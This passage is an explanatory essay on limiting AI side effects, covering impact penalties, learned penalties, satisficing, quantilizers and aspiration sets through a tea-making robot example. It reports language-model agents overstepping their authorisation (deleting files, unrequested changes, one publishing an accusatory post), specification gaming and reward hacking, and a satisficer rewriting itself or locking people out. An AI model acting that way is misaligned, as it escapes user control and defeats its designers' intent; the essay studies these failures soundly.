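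Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty needs to account for the value of an effect, not just its size. In their chemical plant example, they suppose that the AI running the plant finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It should do so, but an impact penalty discourages it. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely. This makes the argument stronger for tea than for carbon dioxide, since people are expected to enjoy a drink.

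In principle, a designer can build such judgements into attainable utility preservation by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about. But Lindner and colleagues point out that these goals then have to be right in every state the agent might reach, and the difficulty of specifying a reward that well was the original problem.

The objection seems right that sorting good effects from bad requires some human values, but that doesn't mean the agent needs all of them. For a narrow task, a short list of permitted effects may be enough. For tea, the list would allow the drinker to taste the tea, enjoy it, warm up, feel less thirsty, become more alert and talk about it. The penalty would apply to all other effects.

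Mistakes in a list of permitted effects tend to do little harm. If the designer forgets to include warmth, the robot serves delicious tea at room temperature, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden effects may lead it to break an irreplaceable vase. A list of permitted effects also works better when the agent gains new abilities, because the penalty still applies to harms nobody anticipated.

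The entries need care, though, because permission to raise the person's satisfaction would cover the drug as well as the tea. The designer could permit satisfaction only up to 8, and only through ordinary ingredients. These are value judgements, but most people could make them for tea in a few minutes. For the cancer cure, the list would have to cover pensions, housing, food supplies and much else, so this reply gets weaker as the task gets broader.

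The agent could also ask its operator about large effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the reward for the task. The tea robot faces such a conflict at λ = 0.1, so it could ask whether it may cheer the person up, and the person would presumably agree.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked. If it can complete the task without changing any of them, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks a person which features it may change. A tea robot that treated satisfaction as locked could complete its task by making tasteless tea, so it would never ask.

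An agent that asks about the largest effects first has a different weakness, because the largest effects may be the wanted ones. In the tea model, it would ask about the 6 units of pleasure before it asked about a remark that lowered satisfaction by 2. The agent might also gain from describing its plans in whatever way won approval, so the designer would have to make sure it didn't prefer a yes to a no.

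An agent that asks permission based on the kind of effect an action has may work better than one that asks based on the effect's size. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7, such as an unrequested call to the airport, went beyond those goals. The study used four categories of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside all four and ran automatically. Cheering someone up with tea would also fall outside these categories, so the robot could make good tea without asking, but it could probably make a hurtful remark without asking too.

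### Learning from feedback

A designer could have the agent learn from people which effects they dislike, instead of writing a list. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out, so a pleasant cup of tea never counts as one. They limit the method to harms that are not catastrophic.

Their agent has two objectives in strict order. It first works out the best it can do at its task. It then looks for the behaviour with the smallest learned penalty, giving up no more than a fixed amount of task performance, which they call the slack. To find how much slack it needs, the agent removes every action that causes a side effect and solves the task again. The difference between the two results is the smallest slack that avoids all the side effects. If no solution remains, the side effects are unavoidable, and a person has to set the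 slack.

The agent can learn the penalty in several ways:

- Random queries: a person gives the exact penalty for actions that the agent picks at random.
- Approval: a person approves or rejects these actions, either rejecting all harmful ones or only the severe ones.
- Corrections: a person watches the agent, stops it when it does something unacceptable and gives it a better action.
- Demonstrations: the agent treats its own plan as harmful wherever it differs from what a person did.
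- Exploration: the agent tries actions itself, preferably in a simulator, and observes the penalties.

A statistical model then extends what the agent has learned to situations it hasn't seen. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with a box that dirties a rug and a car that splashes pedestrians, each on five 15 × 15 grids. The penalty was 10 for severe side effects and 5 for mild ones. Corrections needed the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the side effects after 500 samples, while lenient approval missed the mild ones. Demonstrations didn't always work, even with more data, because the agent learned nothing about states the person never visited.

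The researchers also adapted the single weighted score of Krakovna and colleagues, using a penalty learned from random queries. This method did poorly no matter how much feedback they allowed, although it sometimes came close to the best possible result when given perfect knowledge of the side effects.

Corrections would probably work well for the tea. The person sees the robot remove the tea bag after two seconds and tells it to wait four minutes. The robot then treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable. This might rule out a good cup brewed for three and a half minutes, but the four-minute tea would be fine.

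Slack helps even if the penalty is wrong. Suppose the penalty still counts satisfaction, and the robot may give up at most 0.15 points of task score to reduce it. Excellent tea scores 1 on the task, so the robot has to score at least 0.85, which requires a quality of at least 0.7. It will make tea of exactly that quality, because it uses all its slack even for a small reduction in the penalty. If the penalty were instead weighted by λ, the same mistake could leave the tea with no flavour. But slack protects only what the task score includes. If any cup of tea scores 1, the robot can make tasteless tea without using any slack.

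The method requires the agent to represent the features that determine side effects. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor type from the box-pushing agent's representation, it could no longer learn properly where the rug was a problem. A robot that didn't record brewing time would have similar trouble with flavour. The method also assumes that side effects appear immediately after the action, but someone who drinks strong tea in the evening may not object to it until they can't sleep hours later.

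Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than changing the agent. The same researchers propose that a person make small changes, such as removing the rug, and keep them only if the side effects decrease and the agent can still do its task. Giving the tea-making agent the machine that makes only excellent tea would be a change of this kind.

### Weighing other people's wellbeing

A robot that cared about the person's wellbeing would have a reason to make good tea, not just permission. The method that Klassen and colleagues use for false beliefs already gives the robot such a reason, because it adds the person's expected future reward to the robot's own. The method requires knowing what that reward is, which is difficult to find out.

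An early answer was to have the agent put itself in another agent's place and use its own value estimates to judge that agent's situation. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposed this as a complement to impact penalties. The method works best if both agents want similar things. A tea robot rewarded for deliveries, for example, would be a poor judge of what its owner gets from the tea.

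*Be Considerate* (2021) instead included other agents' rewards directly. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, object that these rewards are hard to obtain in the real world, and propose a method that doesn't need them. Their test is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 points per step. It gets no reward for rescuing a person from a vat and no penalty for smashing the vat.

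The agent learns how valuable each situation would be under many random reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation. If Qᵢ is its estimate for the i-th of N functions, s is its own situation and s′ is the other person's, the two added terms are:

R_side(s, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

R_emp(s′, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s′, a) − Qᵢ(s′, ∅))

The agent's reward is its task reward minus α times the side-effect term plus β times the empathy term, all divided by the average of α and β. The side-effect term counts only losses, while the empathy term counts both gains and losses for the other person. Because the agent gets stuck if it walks into a vat, it learns from its own experience that being in one is bad.

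Tong and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of these terms. The table shows the average share of vats left intact or people rescued over the last 100 training episodes:

| Situation | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Occupied vat in the way: people rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
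| Occupied vat to one side: people rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The second row resembles the tea example. An agent with no concern for anyone almost always rescued the person, but only because the vat was in its way. The side-effect penalty stopped these accidental rescues. Adding empathy restored them, and the penalty still protected empty vats.

The penalty seems to have had less effect when a scene contained both occupied and empty vats. In the most complicated layout, 56.1% of the vats survived with empathy alone and 51.9% with empathy and the penalty together. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty barely changed the results when people were present. They also say their environments, six small grids in which people never moved, were not complex enough.

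This kind of empathy would do little for the tea's flavour, because the random reward functions measure what a person could go on to achieve, not how they feel. Someone trapped in a vat can achieve much less, but someone who has drunk tasteless tea can do nearly everything they could have done after a good cup, so the empathy term would be close to zero for flavour. The robot would have no reason to spoil the tea, but it would make good tea only if the task score rewarded quality. The empathy term might give more weight to caffeine, which could help the person get more done.

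### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Many current agents are language models that use software tools to carry out written requests. Their actions have side effects too, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these by testing agents rather than by penalising impact during training.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any others as collateral damage. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a related internal ticket. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini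 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The 12.8% overstates how often an agent completes a clear task properly and then does something extra. It includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the benchmark automatically counted the goal as met. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

This benchmark is effectively a list of permitted effects, and it avoids the tea problem by counting the agent's actions instead of their consequences. If the agent sends an authorised reply, the customer's reaction doesn't count, whether it is good or bad. Even such a list leaves some room for disagreement. Three annotators who worked without the benchmark's verdicts reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them, but they reached no clear majority on some others.

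*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) similarly labels actions as the requested core of a task, necessary collateral or expansions of scope. For tea, delivering the cup would be part of the core and boiling the water would be necessary collateral. The drinker's pleasure has no obvious label because it isn't an action.

Telling agents what they may do can reduce unwanted effects, but perhaps without improving their judgement about a task's limits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied programming agents that delete unrelated files or change settings that nobody mentioned. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never acted out of scope when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but it did in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement. They conclude that an explicit statement leads agents to match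 its wording instead of working out the limits of the task. A written list of permitted effects might therefore work well for the cases it mentions but give the designer little information about the rest.

Asking for permission also helps reduce unwanted effects. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in the same study, a framework that asks before continuing had much lower rates of unrequested action than more permissive ones. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, asking for confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52–71% for three models, but their success rates fell by 13–17 percentage points.

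Overreach currently seems to be a more common complaint than excessive caution. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) attributes 7.5% of its cases to agents exceeding the intended scope and 1.2% to agents asking for permission unnecessarily. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), 261 of 695 failures involved an agent doing more than the user had asked. After a software maintainer rejected one agent's contribution, the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination. Collections of failures like these don't show how often agents fail overall, and people may be more likely to report a deleted file than a needless question.

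There is little public evidence that developers train these agents with an explicit impact penalty. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's training report, describes penalties for keeping behaviour efficient and reliable, and these cover excessive length, format violations and errors in using tools. Overman and Bayati apply an impact-style penalty to language-model agents, but as a research method for choosing among proposed actions during use. The agents in these studies therefore probably don't have the tea robot's motive for doing a task badly.

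The benchmarks would have trouble detecting an agent that completed its task badly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks whether the agent reached the required final state and made only authorised changes. An agent that sent the right customer a reply too vague to be useful could pass both checks.

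## What satisficing adds and what it does not

A reply that passes every check is good enough for the benchmark, even if it is too vague to be useful. In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking an option because it is good enough. He argued that people and firms rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. He and James March compared this to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, instead of the sharpest needle in it.

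Simon's satisficers stop early because searching uses resources. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets bearing random numbers between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as they like but can cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is x, the next one improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. If each ticket costs 0.02, the player should therefore stop at the first ticket worth 0.8 or more.

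This player is still a maximiser, because stopping at 0.8 gives the highest expected payoff after costs. If tickets were free, the player would keep buying them. An agent that satisfices only to save computation would likewise become more demanding as more computation became available. A designer who wants a lasting limit has to set the threshold directly.

### Many acceptable cups

In the formal version, a satisficer accepts any option whose expected task score is at least t. The tea model gives 0.5 + 0.5q points for tea of quality q and nothing for no tea. For t between 0.5 and 1, a cup is acceptable if:

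q ≥ 2t − 1

At t = 0.5 every cup is acceptable, and at t = 0.9 the quality must be at least 0.8. At t = 1 only excellent tea is acceptable, so the satisficer makes the same tea as a maximiser.

The threshold does not determine which acceptable cup the robot makes. At t = 0.5 it may make tasteless tea, but it has no reason to prefer tasteless tea to excellent tea. A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) proposes that a full description of a satisficer should include the order in which it considers options. If longer brewing makes better tea and the robot considers brewing times from shortest to longest, it stops at the worst acceptable cup. If it starts with the best recipe, it makes excellent tea. If it picks an acceptable quality at random, the average is 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 at t = 0.9.

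The threshold also doesn't limit what the agent does outside the task. An agent that makes a good enough cup of tea still meets the threshold if it floods the kitchen. Another reader makes the same point about an agent that has to make ten paperclips. If a plan that also kills everyone is about as easy as one that only makes the paperclips, the agent may follow whichever plan its search finds first.

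A designer might apply the threshold to the total score, after subtracting the impact penalty. At λ = 0.1, tea of quality q has a total score of 0.3 − 0.1q. A robot that accepts any total of at least 0.25 can make tea up to a quality of 1/2. Raising the threshold rules out better tea, because the penalty makes tasteless tea the highest-scoring option. At a threshold of 0.3, only tasteless tea is acceptable.

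### The acceptable option with the least impact

Armstrong thinks many people picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the minimum effort and disturbs the world no more than it has to. A threshold doesn't produce this behaviour, so the designer has to add it. The reader who proposed an order for the options suggests ranking them by effort and harm to others. An agent keeping a room at the right brightness would then try adjusting the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun.

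In the tea model, the corresponding rule is to minimise the impact R = 2 + 6q among cups that score at least t. Better tea has more impact, so the robot stops at the lowest acceptable quality, q = 2t − 1:

| Threshold t | Quality of the tea | Person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |

With a threshold, the robot has to reach a fixed amount of credit, so it adds flavour until it has enough, and the tea is exactly as good as the threshold requires. A weighted penalty can't reliably produce the two cups in the middle, because the robot switches straight from excellent tea to tasteless tea when λ passes 1/12.

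Unlike the weighted penalty, this rule doesn't depend on the units of satisfaction, because better tea has more impact than worse tea on any scale.

But the threshold rule sets no limit on total impact. Suppose the only tea is in a neighbour's locked kitchen. A robot with a weighted penalty would give up if breaking in counted as more than 1/λ units of change. A robot with a threshold would break in with as little impact as possible, because no other option would meet the threshold. Armstrong wants a satisficer to leave the task undone in such a case. The designer could add a ceiling of, for example, 10 units, which would still allow excellent tea with an impact of 8 units.

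For thresholds below 0.5, the robot can reduce its expected impact by choosing at random whether to make tea. If t = 0.4, making tasteless tea four times out of five gives an expected score of 0.4 and an expected impact of 1.6 units, compared with 2 units for making it every time. The person would then get no tea one time in five. Above 0.5, choosing at random doesn't help. At t = 0.9, making excellent tea nine times out of ten has an expected impact of 7.2 units, while making tea of quality 0.8 every time has an impact of 6.8.

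A fixed threshold can also be impossible to meet. If the leaves are stale and the best possible quality is 0.5, no cup scores more than 0.75, and a robot with a threshold of 0.9 has no acceptable option. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this by using a slack, which sets the threshold relative to the best available score. With stale leaves and a slack of 0.15, the threshold is 0.6 and the robot makes tea of quality 0.2. Armstrong similarly wants the threshold to depend on how easy it is to raise the score, since people usually look at a problem before deciding what counts as good enough.

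None of this helps if the task score omits flavour. If any cup earns one point, tasteless tea meets every threshold from just above zero to one, and the least-impact rule selects it. The rule would probably select it even if R measured only effort, because a two-second brew takes less effort than a four-minute one.

### Filling in what a satisficer leaves open

Armstrong calls the satisficer underdefined because so many kinds of bad behaviour are compatible with reaching a threshold. *Defining a limited satisficer* lists conditions that might rule them out. Suppose a satisficer has the goal u, and many other agents each maximise some different goal v. These agents should find that:

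- they would gain little by changing the satisficer's goal to v, or by trading with it
- its existence tells them little about the future
- its existence makes little difference to the expected value of v

The satisficer also shouldn't do much to help an agent that maximises u, or to resist one that minimises u. A satisficer with a fixed threshold fails the last condition. If someone kept pouring the tea away, the robot would do whatever it took to deliver an acceptable cup, perhaps including locking them out of the kitchen. When a reader raised this problem, Armstrong agreed that he wanted to avoid such behaviour, and said he was following the informal idea of a satisficer more than the formal definition.

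Armstrong's conditions could bring the tasteless tea back, though. If one of the other goals is the drinker's satisfaction, the robot can meet the third condition for that goal only by making tea that the drinker barely enjoys. Armstrong says the conditions should hold for "many" other goals, so a designer could leave this one out. But the designer would again have to know which effects people want.

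### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can modify itself may not stay a satisficer. His example is an agent that values each paperclip at one unit of utility and has a threshold of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips.

Suppose this agent could rewrite itself as a maximiser of the same utility. Whenever a maximiser and a satisficer would decide differently, the maximiser's choice has the higher expected utility. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches the threshold, it can also reach the threshold by becoming a maximiser and then carrying out the plan. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that, without very good rules against such rewriting, people should assume that satisficers are as likely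 to be dangerous as maximisers.

Several readers objected that a satisficer has no need to change if it can already reach its threshold. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable action, while remaining a satisficer might not be. His reply shows that the agent may rewrite itself, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to.

One reader found a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since that meets her threshold, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected total would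 be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

Sally has this problem because she judges each decision separately. If she could commit to a strategy for the whole game, she would choose to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. Another reader pointed out that it would do so only when it had to. When several strategies reach the threshold, the satisficer can still choose between them by its original rule. For the tea robot, that rule could be to have the least impact.

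Other replies concern what the threshold applies to. Armstrong's agent compares the *expected* number of paperclips with 9, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10. If paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing, this gamble would be nearly worthless, and the agent would prefer to make nine. But an agent that maximises this capped score is still a maximiser, with bounded utility, and could keep counting its paperclips to become slightly more certain that it had nine. The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem arises in the same way.

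One reader proposed a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An agent with this score would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range. Armstrong and the reader eventually agreed that they were mostly arguing about the meaning of "satisficer".

The tea robot's behaviour depends heavily on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Under the least-impact rule, it should brew an ordinary cup rather than create a powerful tea maximiser, provided the impact measure includes what the maximiser would do later. But searching for the lowest impact is itself a form of maximisation, so the robot would exploit any gap in the measure, even though it no longer maximises the task score.

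### Satisficing in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument. Consequentialism is the view that actions should be judged by their results. The standard version requires people to do whatever has the best results, so it is wrong to go to the cinema if the time or money could do more good elsewhere. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater, 2023) describes how Michael Slote proposed a less demanding version in 1984, in which any action with good enough results is right.

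The main objection to satisficing comes from cases like one by Tim Mulgan, in which a runaway trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. Someone nearby can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his body falls in the way. If 90% of the best possible outcome is good enough, shooting Bob is permissible, since it saves ten people and kills only one. Ben Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Serving tasteless tea when good tea would be just as easy is a much milder example.

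In his defence of satisficing, as Slater reports it, Richard Yetter Chappell measures "good enough" by effort. He limits how much effort morality can demand in a given situation, and people must do at least as much good as they could with that effort. If they make more effort, they must do as much good as that greater effort allows. Slater illustrates this with a case by Joe Horton in which someone can save one child or two from a collapsing building, but either rescue will crush their arms. They may stay out, but if they go in, they must save both children.

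Chappell's rule would also improve the tea, because it limits the robot's effort but not the benefit. If steeping the leaves properly takes no extra effort, a robot that makes tea at all should make it well. A rule that limits change can't do the same, because the drinker's enjoyment counts towards the change.

Slater replies that the problem returns if the better option takes slightly more effort. Suppose morality demands no effort, five units of effort would do 10 units of good, and slightly more effort would do 10,000. Chappell's rule permits the five-unit option, because it does as much good as possible for that level of effort. If shooting Bob is a little easier than pushing the sandbag, the rule permits the murder. It would also permit tasteless tea if good tea took slightly more work. Slater considers ways to amend the rule, but argues that they either permit similar acts or make morality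 too demanding again.

Some philosophers object that a satisficer may make things worse for no reason. This objection fits a robot with only a threshold better than one that also minimises its impact. The second robot has a reason to make the tea worse, though a bad one, because it counts the drinker's pleasure as part of the impact it should minimise.

### Choosing at random from what people do

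An agent could choose among acceptable options at random, in proportion to how often people choose them, instead of ranking them by impact. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a paper on "quantilizers", announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ways people normally make tea. The agent ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction p, and picks one of those at random.

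Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key property. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/p

Suppose 2% of the cups people make are tasteless, and p = 0.1, so the robot picks at random from the top tenth. Even if all the tasteless cups rank in that tenth, they make up only 0.02/0.1 = 20% of it, so at most 20% of the robot's cups are tasteless. With p = 0.5 the limit is 4%, and with p = 1 the robot imitates people and makes tasteless tea 2% of the time.

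How close it comes to this limit depends on the score:

- If the score rewards quality, the robot picks from the best tenth of human-made cups.
- If any cup earns one point, every cup ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines quantilisers so that tied options keep their relative probabilities, which gives 2% tasteless tea. If the robot may break ties in any order, the limit is still 20%.
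- If the score includes the impact penalty with λ = 0.1, the worst cups rank highest. The robot then reaches the 20% limit, and its other cups are the weakest of those that have any flavour.

The second case is the most encouraging. The designer forgot to reward flavour, but the robot usually makes decent tea because people usually do. The trusted distribution contains knowledge about tea that nobody had to write down. The third case shows that a quantiliser limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't repair the score. A maximiser with the same score would make tasteless tea every time.

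Carey also gives a bound on hidden harm, which is harm that the score doesn't measure. If human actions cause an average hidden harm of k, a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction p of those actions causes an average of at most k/p. This assumes that no action has hidden benefits. Otherwise, large benefits could offset large harms in the human average, and the top tenth of actions might contain only the harmful ones. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

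The experimental results are mixed. Carey changed the rewards in three simulated tasks so that an agent could score well without doing what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley quickly, but the agent earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards without falling, but the agent earned reward for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which the agent could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded attempts per task.

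In all three tasks, quantilisers did better by the designer's standard than agents that maximised the given reward. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when p was 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Their results could differ from the theory because they had to learn from a limited sample of human behaviour and could only approximate the ideal choice.

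The limit also gets weaker when an agent makes many separate choices. If people make tasteless tea on 2% of days, independently, the probability that they make it three days running is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. For a robot at its 20% limit, the probability is 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is a thousand times higher. If the robot instead chose a whole three-day plan at once from the plans people follow, the probability would be at most ten times higher than for people. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* gives a similar warning about an agent that trades on the stock market every day.

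The same post suggests using a language model that has not yet been trained with reinforcement learning as the trusted distribution. A simple approximation is to draw ten suggestions and take the one with the highest score. In the tea example, the chance that at least one of ten suggestions is tasteless is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the chance of getting tasteless tea stays below 20% even if the score always favours it. This works only if the model predicts human behaviour accurately.

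Quantilisers are also a poor fit for tasks that nobody has done before. Nobody has copied a strawberry cell by cell, so the trusted distribution would contain almost no successful attempts to choose from. *When to use quantilization* likewise suggests that the method suits tasks where doing slightly better than a human is enough, and making tea is such a task.

### Aiming at a range

A satisficer has a lower limit but no upper one. Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators in the SatisfIA project design agents that can have both. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest version, which makes the expected value of some variable equal to a target.

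*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several variables. The designer chooses quantities to measure and specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. For example, the instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost. The paper also mentions making a cup of tea as a single objective that might involve several measurements. The agent never adds the measurements into one score, so the designer doesn't need a weight like λ.

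For the tea robot, the designer could ask for a satisfaction between 5 and 8. The lower limit excludes a robot that always makes tasteless tea. A lower limit alone would still allow a robot that always adds a drug to make the person blissfully happy, but the upper limit excludes it. The upper limit also gives the robot a reason not to turn itself into a satisfaction maximiser, as it does in the paperclip example, where the range is 8 to 11.

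At each step of Dima and colleagues' algorithm, the agent freely chooses one candidate action and adds others that lie in different directions from the target. It then assigns the candidates probabilities that keep the expected total acceptable, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. After acting, it calculates a new aspiration for the state it has reached. Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm fulfils any aspiration achievable within the range spanned by a few reference policies, which the agent computes beforehand.

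Suppose the aspiration is an average tea quality between 0.7 and 0.8. If the free choice is a cup of quality 0.75, the robot makes it every time. If the free choice is excellent tea and the candidate on the other side of the range is tasteless, the robot makes excellent tea 80% of the time and tasteless tea 20% of the time. The average is 0.8, which meets the aspiration despite the tasteless cups. Averaging weakens the limit on satisfaction in the same way. If the drug raised satisfaction to 20, the robot could use it a third of the time and serve tasteless tea otherwise, for an average of exactly 8.

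Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, which would favour the steady cup. The designer could also limit the probabilities of particular events, for example by requiring that the person enjoys the tea at least 95% of the time and that the kitchen floods at most 1% of the time. These limits leave much less room for bad cups. They also give the robot no reason to keep working once the chance of success is high enough, which avoids the problem of the apprentice's endless buckets.

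An aspiration set, like a threshold, usually leaves the agent several ways to act. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom for safety. The agent could avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable, or stay close to a default policy learned from watching people. For tea, the default policy would favour ordinary cups, as a quantiliser's trusted distribution does.

They advise against fully minimising any of these safety criteria, because unintended consequences of optimisation are the problem they want to avoid. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that fall as an action does worse on the criteria:

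probability of a ∝ exp(−β · Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ(a))

Here gⱼ(a) is action a's result on criterion j, αⱼ is the weight on that criterion, and β sets how strongly the agent favours low results. Combining the criteria keeps a mistaken one from determining the agent's choice by itself.

Suppose the designer asks for tea with a quality q between 0.5 and 1, and the only criterion, with a weight of 1, is the faulty impact measure 2 + 6q. A robot that fully minimised this measure would always make tea of quality 0.5. The random rule minimises it less thoroughly, especially when β is small, so the person gets better tea on average. If the robot can choose any quality in the range, the average is about 0.71 when β is 1/3 and about 0.53 when β is 5.

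Dima and colleagues' method assumes a finite environment with known probabilities in which the agent can never return to an earlier state, though they report promising early results from learning when only one quantity is measured. The designer also has to choose what to measure. The AI butler's request includes no measure of flavour or enjoyment, so an aspiration-based butler might make good tea by chance, but it would tend to make the tea worse if it also tried to limit its impact on the drinker.

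## How the tea case relates to literal and perverse optimisation

A butler that makes the tea worse to limit its impact follows its instructions but defeats their purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as meeting the literal terms of an objective without producing the result the designer wanted. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get good marks does much the same. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples from AI, which they attribute to how designers specify tasks, because the learning algorithm works well in these cases.

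The same ingenuity can be welcome. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with a move that proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place this move on the same spectrum as specification gaming and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. Similarly, brewing tea for two seconds would be a clever shortcut if the drinker liked weak tea.

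A designer who can't write down the true objective uses a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues say Goodhart's law predicts that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point makes performance on the true objective worse. They often observed this across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

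"Change as little as possible" is a proxy too, since it stands in for "do no harm". The tea model shows the critical point. Suppose the robot thinks of several plans at random and carries out the one with the highest total score at λ = 0.1. Half of its plans do nothing at all, and the rest produce tea whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person's average satisfaction is then:

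| Plans considered | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.12 |

At first, considering more plans mainly makes it more likely that the person gets some tea. Once the robot almost always finds a plan that produces tea, considering more plans only helps it find one that produces worse tea.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, sets a stricter test. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the true reward is the person's satisfaction, the robot's score fails this test even at λ = 0.05, where the best plan is excellent tea. If a robot that made excellent tea half the time and otherwise did nothing switched to always making tasteless tea, its average score would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, but average satisfaction would fall from 5 to 2.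 A full maximiser would make excellent tea, but a robot still learning might serve tasteless tea for a while first.

### Three ways to spoil a request for tea

Suppose a robot earns one point for a cup of tea on the desk. The first cup is what the person wanted, but the robot keeps going to make success slightly more certain, like the broom that keeps filling the cauldron in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

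A loophole in the task score works differently. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block is on top of another but also when it is upside down. The agent turned the block over instead, which was easier than stacking it. A tea robot could similarly serve gravy if a sensor awarded the point for any hot brown liquid.

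With tasteless tea, the misleading measurement is in the penalty, which counts change as a stand-in for harm.

| | Endless cups | Gravy | Tasteless tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person get tea? | Yes, and far too much | No | Yes, but it is bad |
| What is wrong with the score? | It rewards needless certainty | It accepts a substitute | It penalises a wanted change |
| What does an impact penalty do? | Gives the robot a reason to stop | May encourage it | Causes it |

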